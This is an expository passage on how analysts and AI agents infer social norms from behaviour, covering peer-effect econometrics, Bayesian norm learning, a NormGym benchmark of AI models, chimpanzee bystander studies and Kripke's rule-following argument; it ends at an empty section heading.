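One remedy is an exclusion restriction. Blume, Brock and colleagues (2011), in *Identification of Social Interactions*, show that the linear model requires at least one individual characteristic whose group average has no direct effect on behaviour. A bad back might qualify, because it makes a diner return fewer trays, but her colleagues' backs should affect her only through how many trays they return. For that characteristic g = 0, so the coefficient on the group average is bd/(1 − b). If a bad back makes a diner return four fewer trays a month (d = −4) and the coefficient is also −4, then b is 0.5. The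 restriction would fail if people with healthy backs carried trays for their colleagues.

Social networks can provide a similar restriction. Suppose Ben eats with Ana and with Carla, who never meet. Carla's years of service may affect Ben, but they can affect Ana only through Ben's behaviour, so any effect on Ana is evidence of an endogenous interaction. In a closed group there is nobody like Carla, because everyone's friends' friends are also their friends. *Peer Effects in Networks*, a survey by Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin (2019), gives the exact condition. Let I be the identity matrix and G the matrix that averages over each person's friends, so that G² averages over friends' friends. If everyone has a friend and g + bd isn't zero, the linear model is identified if and only if none of I, G and G² is a linear combination of the other two. In a closed group where the average includes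 everyone, G² equals G and the condition fails.

The proviso about g + bd is needed because the two kinds of influence can cancel exactly, as they do when b = 0.5, d = 1 and g = −0.5. The data then look as if nobody influenced anybody. The economist Joshua Angrist used such an example to criticise the network method. Bramoullé and colleagues reply that this cancellation would be a coincidence, which seems fair. It also can't happen if b is positive and g and d have the same sign.

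The method's practical demands are harder to meet. The analyst needs an accurate map of the network, because the method can't use Carla if she and Ana chat in the lift. The friendships must also be unrelated to unrecorded causes of tidiness, but tidy people may well seek each other out. Bramoullé and colleagues warn that errors in measuring x can also produce an apparent peer effect where there is none. An average over several friends contains less noise than one person's figure, so when friends resemble each other, their average can measure the diner's own characteristic better than her recorded figure does.

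Non-linear models offer another way to test whether diners influence each other. William Brock and Steven Durlauf studied yes-or-no choices, such as whether to return a tray today. The group mean is then a share between 0 and 1, so it can't keep rising in a straight line with X. The log-odds of returning a tray will rise in a straight line with X if diners don't influence each other, but if they do, the log-odds will rise fastest where about half of them return it and more slowly near 0% and 100%. This test works only if the direct effect of X on the log-odds is a straight line, and Manski notes that such models require the analyst to know the right curve already. According to Blume and colleagues, Brock and Durlauf later showed that identification fails without further assumptions if groups may differ in unrecorded ways.

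Random assignment removes one such source of difference, since people no longer choose their company. If a firm seated its staff at random and those placed next to tidy colleagues returned more trays, their colleagues would have made the difference, but perhaps through some trait other than tidiness. Bramoullé and colleagues make this point about students whose grades fall when they are paired at random with a smoker. Smokers may also drink more or have lower ability, and either could explain the fall in grades. Combining random assignment with a network identifies b, because friends' friends then have no systematic connection with the diner except through her friends. However, g still mixes the effects of recorded and unrecorded characteristics.

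### Influence through constraints, expectations and preferences

Suppose an analyst has overcome all these problems and knows that b is 0.5. Manski thinks this would accomplish little, because the term "endogenous interaction" covers at least three processes. Other people's actions may change what someone can do (*constraints*), what she believes will follow from her choices (*expectations*), or how she ranks her options (*preferences*).

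All three could operate in a cafeteria. Returned trays fill the rack and leave no room for more, a constraint that would make b smaller. A new employee who sees everyone carry a tray to the rack may conclude that management fines people who don't. Someone else may know there is no fine but return their tray because they don't want to be the odd one out.

Manski's example is drug use among young people in poor areas. The stigma of using a drug may fall as more people use it, or young people may learn from their friends that the drug is enjoyable. Manski suggests that the American crack epidemic of the 1980s may have begun partly through such learning and subsided once people saw what addiction had done to earlier users. If so, a campaign about the effects of crack could have worked early on but would have been unnecessary later. It would not have changed any desire young people had to do what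 their friends did.

This suggests a test, because new information should weaken imitation that comes from learning but not a conditional preference. For norms, the result depends on what the information is about. Telling diners that there is no fine would stop those who had inferred one from their colleagues' behaviour. Telling them that nobody minds about the trays would stop the norm-followers too, because a norm depends on beliefs about what others approve of. Later sections cover experiments that give people this kind of information. In Manski's terms, a norm works through both preferences and expectations.

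His category of preference interactions is also much wider than norms, since it includes conventions such as which side of the road to drive on.

### Complementarity and conformity

Some models try to separate two kinds of preference interaction. With *complementarity*, an action pays more when others do it too. With *conformity*, people dislike deviating from the average in either direction. Suppose α is a diner's private motive for returning trays, and that returning them gets more tiresome the more she returns. With complementarity, she chooses y to maximise

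αy − y²/2 + bmy, which gives y = α + bm.

With conformity of strength λ, she maximises

αy − y²/2 − (λ/2)(y − m)², which gives y = (α + λm)/(1 + λ).

A diner with α = 4 and b = 0.5 will return 4 + 0.5m trays, and so will one with α = 8 and λ = 1. Because both respond identically to their colleagues, the analyst can't tell the two kinds of diner apart, even with a perfect estimate of b.

A change in the private motive can distinguish complementarity from conformity. Suppose free coffee raises every diner's α by 2. With complementarity, the average number of trays returned rises by 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4, because each diner's extra trays encourage the others. With conformity, it rises by only 2, because everyone moves together and nobody has any more reason to catch up. Bramoullé and colleagues use this contrast, from work by Vincent Boucher and Bernard Fortin, to correct a widespread belief that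 endogenous peer effects always multiply the effect of a policy. To use it as a test, the analyst needs to know how much the coffee raised α. The analyst could learn this from people who eat alone, who would return two more trays in either case, but only if they are otherwise like everyone else.

Other parts of the diner's preferences never show in her choices. She may be delighted or annoyed that her colleagues return their trays, but if this doesn't change what she does with her own, an analyst can't learn it from any record of trays. The analyst can therefore estimate correctly how people respond to each other and still not know whether they are better off for it. Predictions are also less reliable. An attempt to use peer effects to compose groups of students at the US Air Force Academy failed, and Bramoullé and colleagues think the likely reason is that estimates of this kind don't reveal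 the underlying causes.

### Microfinance in Indian villages

A recent study shows how much can depend on the form of the norm in a model. Chadha (2026), in *When the Norm is Wrong*, analyses 6,733 households in 29 villages in Karnataka, southern India, where a lender began offering small loans in 2007. About 17% of the households joined. A survey before the lender arrived recorded who visited whom, and the average household had 5.75 neighbours in this network.

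Models of this kind usually take the norm to be the average behaviour of someone's neighbours. Chadha instead estimates its form. If p is a neighbour's probability of joining, the norm N is

N = (average of p^β)^(1/β).

When β = 1, N is the ordinary average of the neighbours' probabilities of joining. As β grows, N approaches the highest of these probabilities, and as β becomes very negative, it approaches the lowest. For a household whose neighbours have probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, the average is 0.2, the maximum 0.4 and the minimum 0.1.

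A household with n neighbours responds to N with strength θ₁n + θ₂. Chadha calls θ₁ complementarity and θ₂ conformity. The data can separate them because some households have more neighbours than others, but this relies on the assumption that complementarity grows with the number of neighbours and conformity doesn't. If disapproval from ten neighbours weighs more than disapproval from two, some of the estimated complementarity is social pressure.

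Chadha rejects the ordinary average (p = 0.03) in favour of something close to the maximum. Chadha then asks which households a planner with a fixed budget should subsidise to get as many as possible to join.

| | Average imposed | Form estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Complementarity, θ₁ | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Conformity, θ₂ | 1.54 | 2.06 |
| Total strength with 5.75 neighbours | 2.57 | 2.37 |
| Households to subsidise | 132 | 77 |
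| Village leaders among households chosen only by this model | 12% | 62% |
| Predicted rise in share of households joining | 1.9 points | 10.9 points |

The two models give nearly the same estimate of the total strength of peer influence, but they divide it differently and select almost entirely different households, with only 19 on both lists. If the most enthusiastic neighbour sets the norm, it makes sense to concentrate on well-connected people who are already likely to join, and in these villages many of those are leaders such as teachers and shopkeepers. The last row of the table contains each model's predictions, since nobody has tried either policy.

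The estimates of conformity are fragile. Their confidence intervals overlap, so the data don't firmly establish that imposing the average understates conformity. A bigger problem is that the estimates depend on how the model treats isolated households. About 9% of households have no neighbours in the network, and they join less often. Chadha's main model gives them their own baseline. Without it, estimated conformity turns negative (−0.73) and the estimated norm moves from the maximum to the minimum. The model also assumes that neighbours' characteristics have no direct effect (g = 0 in the earlier notation) and that the network is unrelated to unrecorded reasons for joining.

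Learning could also explain why one keen neighbour seems to matter so much. The lender had first told village leaders about the loans, and a household may need to hear from only one satisfied borrower. Chadha assumes that households know about the programme, but they could still learn from a neighbour whether the loans are worth having. The model would then count this learning, which Manski calls an expectations interaction, as conformity.

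### What "norm" means in these models

In Chadha's model, as in most of this literature, the norm is a summary of what a person's peers do or are likely to do. Manski lists "social norms" among the many names for endogenous effects, along with "contagion", "bandwagons" and "herd behavior". Such a norm corresponds at most to an empirical expectation. The models contain no normative expectations, so they would not distinguish a village where people think everyone ought to borrow from one where people merely like to do what their neighbours do.

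The near-maximum form fits Bicchieri's definition especially badly. Her definition requires people to believe that most of their reference network follows the rule. But fewer than one household in five joined in these villages, and the supposed norm is the behaviour of whichever neighbour was most likely to join.

The cafeteria model shows how a norm might still contribute to an estimated peer effect. In the model, a norm adds kq to a diner's log-odds of returning her tray, where q is the share of diners she thinks support the rule. Suppose she estimates this share partly from what she sees, so that q rises by 5 percentage points for every 10-point rise in the return rate. With k = 2.5, a rise in the return rate from 0 to 100% would then add 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 to her log-odds. An analyst would find a peer effect of 1.25, but could find the same effect if the diner didn't care about others'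 opinions and just liked to fit in.

The absence of a peer effect does not rule out a norm either. If the diner already knows what her colleagues think, seeing a few more or fewer trays on the tables may not change her mind.

### The same tastes, different practices

When people influence each other strongly enough, the same tastes and circumstances can support more than one pattern of behaviour. Suppose each diner's log-odds of returning her tray are −2.5 + 5m, where m is now the share of diners who return theirs. If 86% do, the log-odds are 1.8, so each diner returns hers about 86% of the time. If 14% do, the log-odds are −1.8, so each returns hers about 14% of the time. Both rates are therefore stable equilibria. A rate of 50% is also an equilibrium, but an unstable one, since a small rise or fall would grow until the rate reached 86% or 14%. This model can have more than one equilibrium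 only if the coefficient on m is above 4, because the slope of the logistic curve is never more than one quarter.

Two villages with identical tastes could therefore settle on different practices because of a forgotten accident. An analyst who explained the two return rates by taste alone would wrongly conclude that the villages' tastes differed by about 3.6 in log-odds.

Inferring mutual influence from a difference between groups is just as risky. Blume and colleagues discuss why fewer pupils finish high school in poor neighbourhoods. If pupils want to do as their peers do, poor neighbourhoods may have a low-graduation equilibrium that rich ones lack, or both may have two equilibria and have ended up in different ones. But poor parents may also have less to spend on education, and the schools may be worse in ways nobody has measured. Different practices are evidence of multiple equilibria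 only to the extent that the analyst can be sure everything else is the same.

Multiple equilibria also make predictions unreliable, because a model that allows two outcomes doesn't determine which will occur. Chadha checked for this by starting the calculation once with nobody joining and once with everybody joining. For the 29 villages together, both starting points led to the same equilibrium. When Chadha divided the villages by wealth and caste and estimated each group separately, they did not lead to the same equilibrium for some groups.

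A temporary incentive could provide better evidence than a comparison of villages. In a cafeteria stuck at a 14% return rate, free coffee that added 1 to everyone's log-odds would eventually push the rate above 90%. When the coffee stopped, the rate would settle at 86%. If the diners chose independently, it would fall back to 14% unless they had formed a habit. Even if the analyst could rule out habit, the lasting change would show only that each diner's choice depended on what the others did. Drivers who all switched to the other side of the road for a month would have just as good a reason to stay there, whether or not anyone thought they ought to.

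## Inferring a norm from shared conduct and from reactions to violations

Most working methods for inferring norms assume that everyone in a setting is subject to the same norms but has their own desires. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) proposes that people reason this way when they arrive somewhere new. If one diner returns her tray, she may just like returning trays. If everyone does, including people with nothing else in common, personal liking becomes a less plausible explanation. The assumption helps separate people's tastes from the penalty for breaking a norm, because it treats the penalty as the same for everyone while letting tastes vary.

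### A calculation with five diners

Suppose five diners finish lunch and leave for a meeting, a train, the gym, the smoking area and the car park. The rack is out of everyone's way, which lowers each diner's log-odds of returning a tray by 1, as in the cafeteria model. A quarter of people have a taste for returning trays, which raises their log-odds by 2, but the analyst can't tell who they are. A norm, if there is one, raises everyone's log-odds by 2. These assumptions give the following chances of returning a tray.

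| | No norm | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| Diner without the taste | 27% | 73% |
| Diner with the taste | 73% | 95% |
| Average over all diners | 38% | 79% |

Before watching anyone, the analyst thinks there is a 20% chance of a norm, or odds of 1 to 4. Under *Bayes' rule*, the analyst multiplies these odds by the probability of each observation if there is a norm, divided by its probability if there isn't. The probability that a diner returns a tray is 0.786 if there is a norm and 0.384 if there isn't, so each return multiplies the odds by about 2.05. The probability of a norm rises to 34% after one diner returns a tray, 68% after three and 90% after all five. A tray left on the table would multiply the odds by 0.35, cancelling the effect of about one and a half returns.

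The same observations change the analyst's view of each diner's taste. When the first diner returns her tray, the probability that she has the taste rises from 25% to 42%. It falls to 32% after the other four return theirs, because a norm now explains much of what she did.

Watching one diner at five lunches would be less informative. If she returned her tray every time, the probability of a norm would reach only 62%, since a diner with the taste would often do the same. If an endless record showed that she returned her tray 73% of the time, she could have the taste without there being a norm, or lack the taste and be following a norm, and the probability of a norm would settle at 43%. Endless records of many diners would reveal whether there was a norm, but only if the analyst assumed in advance how common the taste is. A quarter of the diners would have a return rate of 73% if there were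 no norm, compared with three quarters if there were one.

### How people judge the tray scene

Tan and Ong tested their proposal on 200 participants in the United States, using two short illustrated stories. In one, Bailey finishes a meal in a restaurant with a tray-return station and leaves the tray on the table. Casey, who has been watching without Bailey's knowledge, can either say nothing or ask Bailey to return the tray. In the other, Avery drops crumpled paper in the street while Darcy watches.

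Some participants estimated how likely the norm was, what the characters wanted, and what people would do with or without the norm and the desire. Tan and Ong put these estimates into several causal models and worked out what someone should conclude from the characters' actions. They then compared the results with what other participants concluded.

In the fully connected model, norms affect actions both directly and by changing desires. In the joint-effect model, norms and desires both affect actions, but norms do not affect desires. In the desire-mediation model, norms affect actions only by changing desires. Of the two reduced models, one leaves out norms and the other leaves out desires. The table gives each model's correlation with the participants' average conclusions.

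| Model | Tray scene | Litter scene |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Joint effect | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desire mediation | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

Participants combined evidence from both characters. They thought the norm was less likely to exist after the first character broke it, and more likely again if the second character objected.

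The results for the tray scene were inconsistent, though. Participants thought that people would be more likely to want to return a tray if the norm existed, which contradicts the joint-effect model. They also thought that the norm would make people more likely to return a tray whether or not they wanted to, which contradicts the desire-mediation model. Yet the desire-mediation model fitted their conclusions best, and the model without norms did as well as the fully connected one. Tan and Ong suspect that the averages concealed large differences between participants' intuitions. They favour the fully connected model because it did best in the litter scene, but its average correlation over both scenes is only slightly higher than the joint-effect model's (0.939 against 0.931).

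A high correlation is also easy to achieve here, since a model's predictions need only roughly track a small set of averages. Many participants were sure of the norm before they saw anyone act, so seeing people comply could add little to their confidence. Because the stories were fictional, there was no true norm to check participants' conclusions against.

### Norms that people seldom break

When a norm works well, an observer may wait a long time to see a violation. Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, developed a method that lets artificial agents learn norms from compliance instead. The observer first infers an agent's goal from its actions, then generates every other plan that would have achieved it. Anything that appears in the alternatives but never in agents' actual behaviour may be forbidden, and anything they do every time may be obligatory.

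Suppose travellers from Aberdeen to Paris could change planes in London, but all go another way. Travellers from Aberdeen to Rome or Madrid avoid London too. An observer concludes that there may be a rule against passing through London.

In the basic version, a single traveller seen in London would permanently rule out the prohibition. An extended version counts cases for and against and keeps a prohibition if the ratio is above a threshold. If 57 travellers avoid London and three go through it, the ratio is 19, so with a threshold of 10, the prohibition is kept.

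Like the constraint-inference methods discussed earlier, this one assumes that the observer knows how much the agents value their options. If flights through London cost more, travellers will avoid them even if no rule forbids them, and Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge that differences in cost produce false positives. A place that agents can reach only through forbidden places will also look forbidden. That mistake is harmless to a newcomer who only wants to avoid trouble, but it matters to someone trying to identify the norms. The list of possible obligations also grows as the observer sees more plans, and Oren and Meneguzzi suggest that some entries may be informal conventions, or things agents do because they have no better choice.

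### Learning many norms at once

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, combine planning with the Bayesian calculation. Their *norm-augmented Markov game* extends the Markov decision process to several agents, each with beliefs about which norms are in force. A norm ν is a function that equals 1 if an agent's history h violates it and 0 if the history complies. If R is the agent's ordinary reward, P(ν) its belief in the norm and C(ν) the cost it attaches to a violation, then it acts to maximise the total over time of

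R − Σ P(ν) C(ν) ν(h),

where the sum runs over all the candidate norms. An agent that is 30% sure of a norm and attaches a cost of 10 to breaking it therefore treats a violation as costing 3.

After seeing another agent take action a in state s, the learner updates its belief in each norm by

new P(ν) ∝ π(a | h, s, ν) P(ν), with π(a | h, s, ν) ∝ exp Q^ν(s, a).

This is Bayes' rule with the softmax policy from earlier sections. Q^ν(s, a) is the value of the action to an agent that follows ν. The learner computes this value by planning. To keep the calculation manageable, the learner treats each norm as if it were the only one and assumes that everyone else already knows the norms for certain.

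In the main experiment, one learner joined three experienced agents in a simulated orchard beside a river. All the agents liked apples, which grew back more slowly as the river got dirtier. The experienced agents followed five norms. For example, nobody could take apples from another agent's territory, the cleaner had to clean the river when it was more than 30% dirty, and the farmer had to pay the cleaner in apples.

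The learner chose among 68 candidate norms and learned most of the five norms within 300 steps, whereas methods that learn habits by trial and error can need millions. If we count a norm as learned once the learner assigns it a probability of 95%, the learner found 83% of the true norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were true.

Some of the false norms were what Oldenburg and Tan call "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". The learner inferred that agents must not move when the river was more than 55% dirty, but the cleaner never let it get that dirty. Shah and colleagues' algorithm made the same mistake with tiles that no agent had reason to visit. Other false norms overlapped with true ones. Since the learner assessed each norm separately, evidence for a rule about a river that was 30% dirty also supported a rule about one that was 40% dirty.

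The learner also made the opposite error. After 300 steps, its average belief in the farmer's duty to pay was only 0.4. The farmer had to run after the cleaner to pay, and often failed, so the learner tended to conclude that the duty didn't exist. A person would distinguish a farmer who tries and fails from one who doesn't try, but that requires inferring intentions.

In another experiment, three learners started with no norms. Each tried out possible norms, and the others took its behaviour as evidence that those norms were in force. The learners were designed to want to follow whatever norms they believed were in force, so a mistaken belief in a shared norm could become true. The group converged on a shared set of norms, many of them pointless. An outside analyst who arrived later would correctly infer from the learners' behaviour that they shared these norms, even though the norms had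 begun as a misunderstanding.

### Rebuking a stranger

The agents in the orchard did not punish each other. In real life, reactions to a violation can be stronger evidence of a norm than compliance. Suppose Casey, a stranger, tells Bailey off for leaving a tray. This is awkward and could start a quarrel, so suppose one stranger in a hundred would do it if there were no norm, and one in ten if there were. The rebuke then multiplies the odds of a norm by 10, slightly more than three returned trays would together. If the analyst initially gave a norm a 20% probability, Bailey's abandoned tray lowers it to 8%, and Casey's rebuke then raises it to 46%. If Casey says nothing, the probability stays close to 8%, because most strangers would keep quiet either way.

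The strength of this evidence depends on how likely Casey would be to object without a norm. Suppose Casey has to clear the tables, and so would object 30% of the time even without a norm, compared with 40% of the time with one. The objection then raises the probability that a norm exists only from 8% to 10%.

It is always possible that a rebuker simply dislikes the outcome. Tan and Ong allow for this in their models by giving Casey a desire about the tray as well as a norm to enforce, and their participants thought both more likely after Casey objected. People are unlikely to take the trouble to rebuke someone over a mild dislike, but someone who detests mess may gladly do so. Rebukes of the same act by several strangers are stronger evidence of a norm, again assuming that norms are shared and dislikes aren't.

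Some theorists wouldn't see dislike as a rival explanation. *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* (Monsó and Moore, 2023) summarises the psychologist Cecilia Heyes's account, in which people enforce norms by rewarding behaviour they like and protesting against behaviour they dislike. Talk about what is appropriate is an addition to this enforcement. If Heyes is right, a group in which most people dislike abandoned trays and say so already has the beginnings of a norm. Bicchieri's definition would still require people to believe that others think one ought to return trays.

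### Learning from sanctions in NormGym

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models by placing a newcomer in a simulated community, such as a café or a clothing shop, with a hidden norm about, say, which door to use or how to queue. The norms were arbitrary so that no model could know them from its training. For 200 steps, the newcomer pursued its own goals while it watched the others. A red cross appeared on any agent that broke the norm, which removed any doubt about what the sanction meant. Li and colleagues then tested the newcomer in new situations where the shortest route would always break the norm.

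The best model, Claude Opus 5, completed its task without a violation in 55.3% of tests. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44.0% of tests, but in 90.7% when it was told the norm, so its main difficulty was learning the norm rather than following it. The models' stated beliefs became more accurate mainly after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after they saw agents comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other social groups. It kept this belief while other agents made 173 moves that would have broken such a rule, none of which was marked with a red cross. In a Bayesian calculation, each of these moves would have counted against the belief.

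GPT-5.6 Sol used sanctions to distinguish norms from common habits. Li and colleagues took eight norms on which the model had scored perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody punished. The model never mistook the habit for the norm, though it scored lower on two of the eight.

### Chimpanzees watching infanticide

Researchers who study animal norms cannot ask a chimpanzee what it thinks others ought to do, so they must rely on behaviour. Rudolf von Rohr, Burkart and van Schaik (2010), in *Evolutionary precursors of social norms in chimpanzees*, argue that uniform behaviour is weak evidence of a norm. Chimpanzees in one group may all fish for termites in the same way because it works. A victim's protest is also weak evidence, since the victim has been hurt and so has a personal reason to protest. The researchers therefore look at how uninvolved bystanders react, meaning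 witnesses who are neither relatives nor friends of the victim, because these bystanders gain nothing obvious by protesting and risk retaliation.

Chimpanzees are usually very tolerant of infants, which might reflect a norm against harming them. In *Chimpanzees’ Bystander Reactions to Infanticide*, Rudolf von Rohr, van Schaik and colleagues (2015) showed films to 17 chimpanzees in two Swiss zoos. The films showed unfamiliar chimpanzees cracking nuts, hunting a small monkey, fighting other adults, or attacking and killing an infant. At the first showing, the zoo chimpanzees spent about 27% of the time watching the infanticide film, compared with 6% to 8% for the others.

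The researchers tested several other explanations:

- Novelty doesn't explain the difference, because infants had been killed in both groups before, while hunting was new to the chimpanzees and attracted little attention.
- Mothers with dependent young watched no longer than the others, so fear for their own infants is unlikely to be the reason.
- The hunting and fighting films contained more than twice as much frantic movement as the infanticide film.
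- Infant screams may have drawn a little extra attention, but far too little to account for the result.

However, the chimpanzees did not scratch, yawn or pace more during the infanticide film, so there was no sign that it upset them more than the other films did. One female, Xindra, made 88% of all the threats towards the screen. She threatened it most during the infanticide film, but one animal's behaviour is weak evidence.

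The researchers distinguish a *quasi* norm, in which cues such as screams trigger a reaction automatically, from a *proto* norm, in which the animal reacts because the event violates its expectations about how others should behave. They think their results fit a proto norm best, and suggest that chimpanzees may react emotionally only to violations in their own group. (A *collective* norm, which they consider probably unique to humans, also requires an awareness that the group shares the expectation.)

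But long looks are a common sign of surprise in animals. Infanticide is rare, and a chimpanzee could be surprised by it without any sense that it is wrong. The films may have violated only an empirical expectation.

Bystanders' behaviour in other settings is mixed. Observers have seen wild chimpanzees scream at attacks on infants and even try to stop them. *Intra-community infanticide in wild, eastern chimpanzees* describes a 2016 case in which a male killed a six-day-old infant in a party that included three other adult females, and nobody intervened. This is weak evidence against a norm, since confronting an adult male is dangerous. A theft experiment provides stronger evidence. According to the review *The emergence of human prosociality*, dominant chimpanzees would collapse a food table when another chimpanzee took their own food, but did not punish a thief who took food from someone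 else, even from a relative. The review concludes that individual learning and fear of retaliation are enough to explain the "rules" that primates follow.

### Does a norm need third-party punishment?

Some sceptics treat punishment by uninvolved bystanders as the only adequate behavioural evidence of a norm because, they argue, no other behaviour distinguishes a response to a broken norm from a response to a frustrated personal preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity* (2026) attributes this view to Schlingloff and Moore and to Schmidt and Rakoczy. Casey's case suggests that even this evidence is imperfect, because a bystander can have preferences too. The encyclopedia's clearest animal example is the cleaner fish, which eats parasites off larger "client" fish. Males chase away females that bite the client instead of eating its parasites, but a male may only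 be protecting his source of food.

The requirement may also be too strict, since people in some societies rarely punish on behalf of strangers. In *Human and nonhuman norms*, Andrews, Fitzpatrick and Westra (2024) propose a broader definition that includes little about psychology. They look for *normative regularities*, which are socially maintained patterns of conformity within a community. People who drink a lot of water on a hot day conform to a pattern, but nobody rewards them for it or punishes those who don't, so it isn't a norm. Social maintenance can include rewards such as acceptance into a group.

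Two female chimpanzees joined a zoo group in which females walked with crossed arms. One of them adopted the walk and later seemed better integrated than the other. The group may have accepted her as a reward for conforming, but she may also have been more sociable to begin with, and so both made friends and copied them. Andrews and colleagues acknowledge that researchers generally don't know what happens to animals that deviate. Heyes writes in *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company* that if newcomers to a group of vervet monkeys adopted its food preferences *because* the residents rewarded conformity or punished deviation, that would be evidence of a norm.

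Under such a definition, an analyst could in principle establish a norm from behaviour alone, by recording who deviates, how the others respond and whether their responses maintain the pattern. But the definition also covers Mormon crickets, which march in swarms and eat any neighbour that stops marching. Andrews and colleagues accept this because they want to identify normative regularities first and investigate the psychology behind them afterwards. Sánchez (2024), in *Theory-Construction in Comparative Cognition*, objects that researchers who attribute norms to animals should care about psychological capacities from the start. A cricket that marches to avoid being eaten has much the same motive as a diner who returns her tray to avoid a fine.

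The sceptical chapter *On the uniqueness of human normative attitudes* suggests that ape life may involve individual preferences, power relationships and regularities, but no norms. Andrews and colleagues could agree with supporters of this view on every observation of a group of chimpanzees and still disagree about whether the group has norms. Further observation would show which patterns the group maintains socially, but it couldn't resolve a disagreement about how to define a norm.

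### When tastes are shared and norms are not

The calculation with five diners assumed no shared tastes. Suppose instead that everyone in the building might have an extra taste for returning trays, perhaps because the firm hires tidy people, and that this would also add 2 to each diner's log-odds. Before lunch, the analyst gives a 20% chance to a norm, 10% to a shared taste and 70% to neither. After five returned trays, these become 63%, 31% and 6%. Watching more diners will eventually rule out "neither", but a norm will remain exactly twice as likely as a shared taste, as it was before lunch.

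Shared incentives cause the same problem, as in the peer-effect models of the previous section. Watching people from different backgrounds makes a shared taste less plausible, but it doesn't help with a fine, which applies to everyone in the room. Rebukes can help in both cases, since people who drink because they are thirsty don't usually scold those who aren't drinking. (People may also be wrong about whether others support a norm, which a later section discusses.)

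The assumption that norms are shared can fail too. Suppose a norm requires staff, but not visitors, to return their trays. At the return rates in the first table, about 79 of 100 staff and 38 of 100 visitors will return theirs. An analyst who pools the two groups and considers only a norm for everyone or no norm at all will put the probability of a norm below 1%, even though half the diners are subject to one.

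Norms of this kind are also harder to learn. In another of Oldenburg and Tan's experiments, agents died and young ones replaced them. A ban on eating too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but the cleaner's duty disappeared even with lifespans of 600 steps, partly because a young cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from. In NormGym, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 69% of tests with norms about where agents could go, but only 30% with norms about sharing resources, some of which depended on an agent's social group. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 69% and 48%, respectively.

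An analyst can allow for norms that apply to only part of a group. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), which reviews methods of norm identification, lists how to detect sub-communities and how to tell individual norms from societal ones among its research questions. But dividing the group into more subgroups weakens the inference from shared conduct to a norm, because people in a small subgroup are more likely to share a taste. If a norm applies to only one person, nobody else's compliance can help distinguish it from that person's taste.

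## Which rule a pattern of behaviour follows

Suppose the analyst is now certain that the diners follow a norm about trays but doesn't know what it requires. People may have to return their own trays, keep the tables clear, or return their trays only when the cafeteria is busy. If every lunch on record was busy and everyone returned their own tray, all three rules fit the record. Some philosophers have argued that rival rules would always remain, even if the analyst knew everything about how a person would behave.

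### Plus and quus

The best-known version of the argument comes from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose a woman has never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57 and she answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, "quus", which Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, defines as follows:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

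If the sceptic is right, she should have answered 5. The suggestion is absurd, but it fits every sum she had done before. She can't reply that she had told herself to answer 125, because she had never considered this sum. She may say that she learned a general method for adding, but the sceptic can reinterpret its instructions in the same way.

Different norms can fit the same past behaviour. If diners in a canteen have returned their trays after every lunch so far, their behaviour fits the norm "Return your tray", but it also fits "Return your tray until the end of 2030, then leave it on the table".

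The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the sceptic allows the woman a perfect memory and access to all the facts about her own mind and behaviour. If even these facts fit both functions, the sceptic concludes, there is no fact about which one she meant, and so nothing to identify. Kripke presented this argument without endorsing it. An analyst who rejects the conclusion still has the problem that a finite record of behaviour fits endlessly many rules.

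### Dispositions include mistakes

One reply is that a person's rule depends on what she would do, including in cases that never arise. On this view, the woman meant plus because she was disposed to answer 125 before anyone asked. Kripke's sceptic objects that some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to add them. The sceptic can then redefine quus to differ from plus only for those numbers.

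The other objection is that people are disposed to make mistakes. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry, so she answers 28 to 19 + 19. If her dispositions determined her rule, 28 would be the right answer, because she would be correctly following a rule for adding without carrying. To say that she adds badly, we need a standard that doesn't come from her own answers. Kripke's more general point is that someone who means plus *should* answer 125, whether or not she will.

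People can make mistakes in following a cafeteria's rules, even though those rules don't involve very large numbers. Suppose a diner returns her tray at every lunch except when she is on the phone. She may follow the rule "return your tray" but get distracted by calls, or she may follow the rule "return your tray unless you are on the phone" perfectly. Her dispositions are the same in both cases, much as the same policy fitted different combinations of planner and reward. Bicchieri's definition of a norm has the same problem, because it relies on dispositions to choose. Even if forgetting a tray doesn't count as choosing to leave it, an analyst would still have to decide which trays the diner had forgotten.

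### Conforming to a rule and following it

The philosopher Robert Brandom argued in 1994 against treating norms as mere regularities in behaviour. Any series of actions fits many patterns, so whatever a person does next will break some and continue others. If a diner returns a hundred trays and leaves the next one, she breaks the pattern "returns every tray" but continues the pattern "returns the first hundred". An analyst can call the last tray a violation only after choosing "returns every tray" as the rule. Brandom also denied that all norms could be explicit instructions. People can apply an instruction correctly or incorrectly, so if every norm were explicit, they would need a further instruction for applying it, and so on without end.

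*Conforming* to a rule means doing what it requires, for whatever reason. *Following* a rule also requires accepting it and acting because of it. A diner who puts her tray on the rack to free her hands conforms to "return your tray" without following it. Another may try to follow the rule but fail to conform because she puts her tray on a trolley she mistakes for the rack. A record of trays can show that someone conformed to a rule, but whether she followed it depends on why she acted.

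### Idealised dispositions

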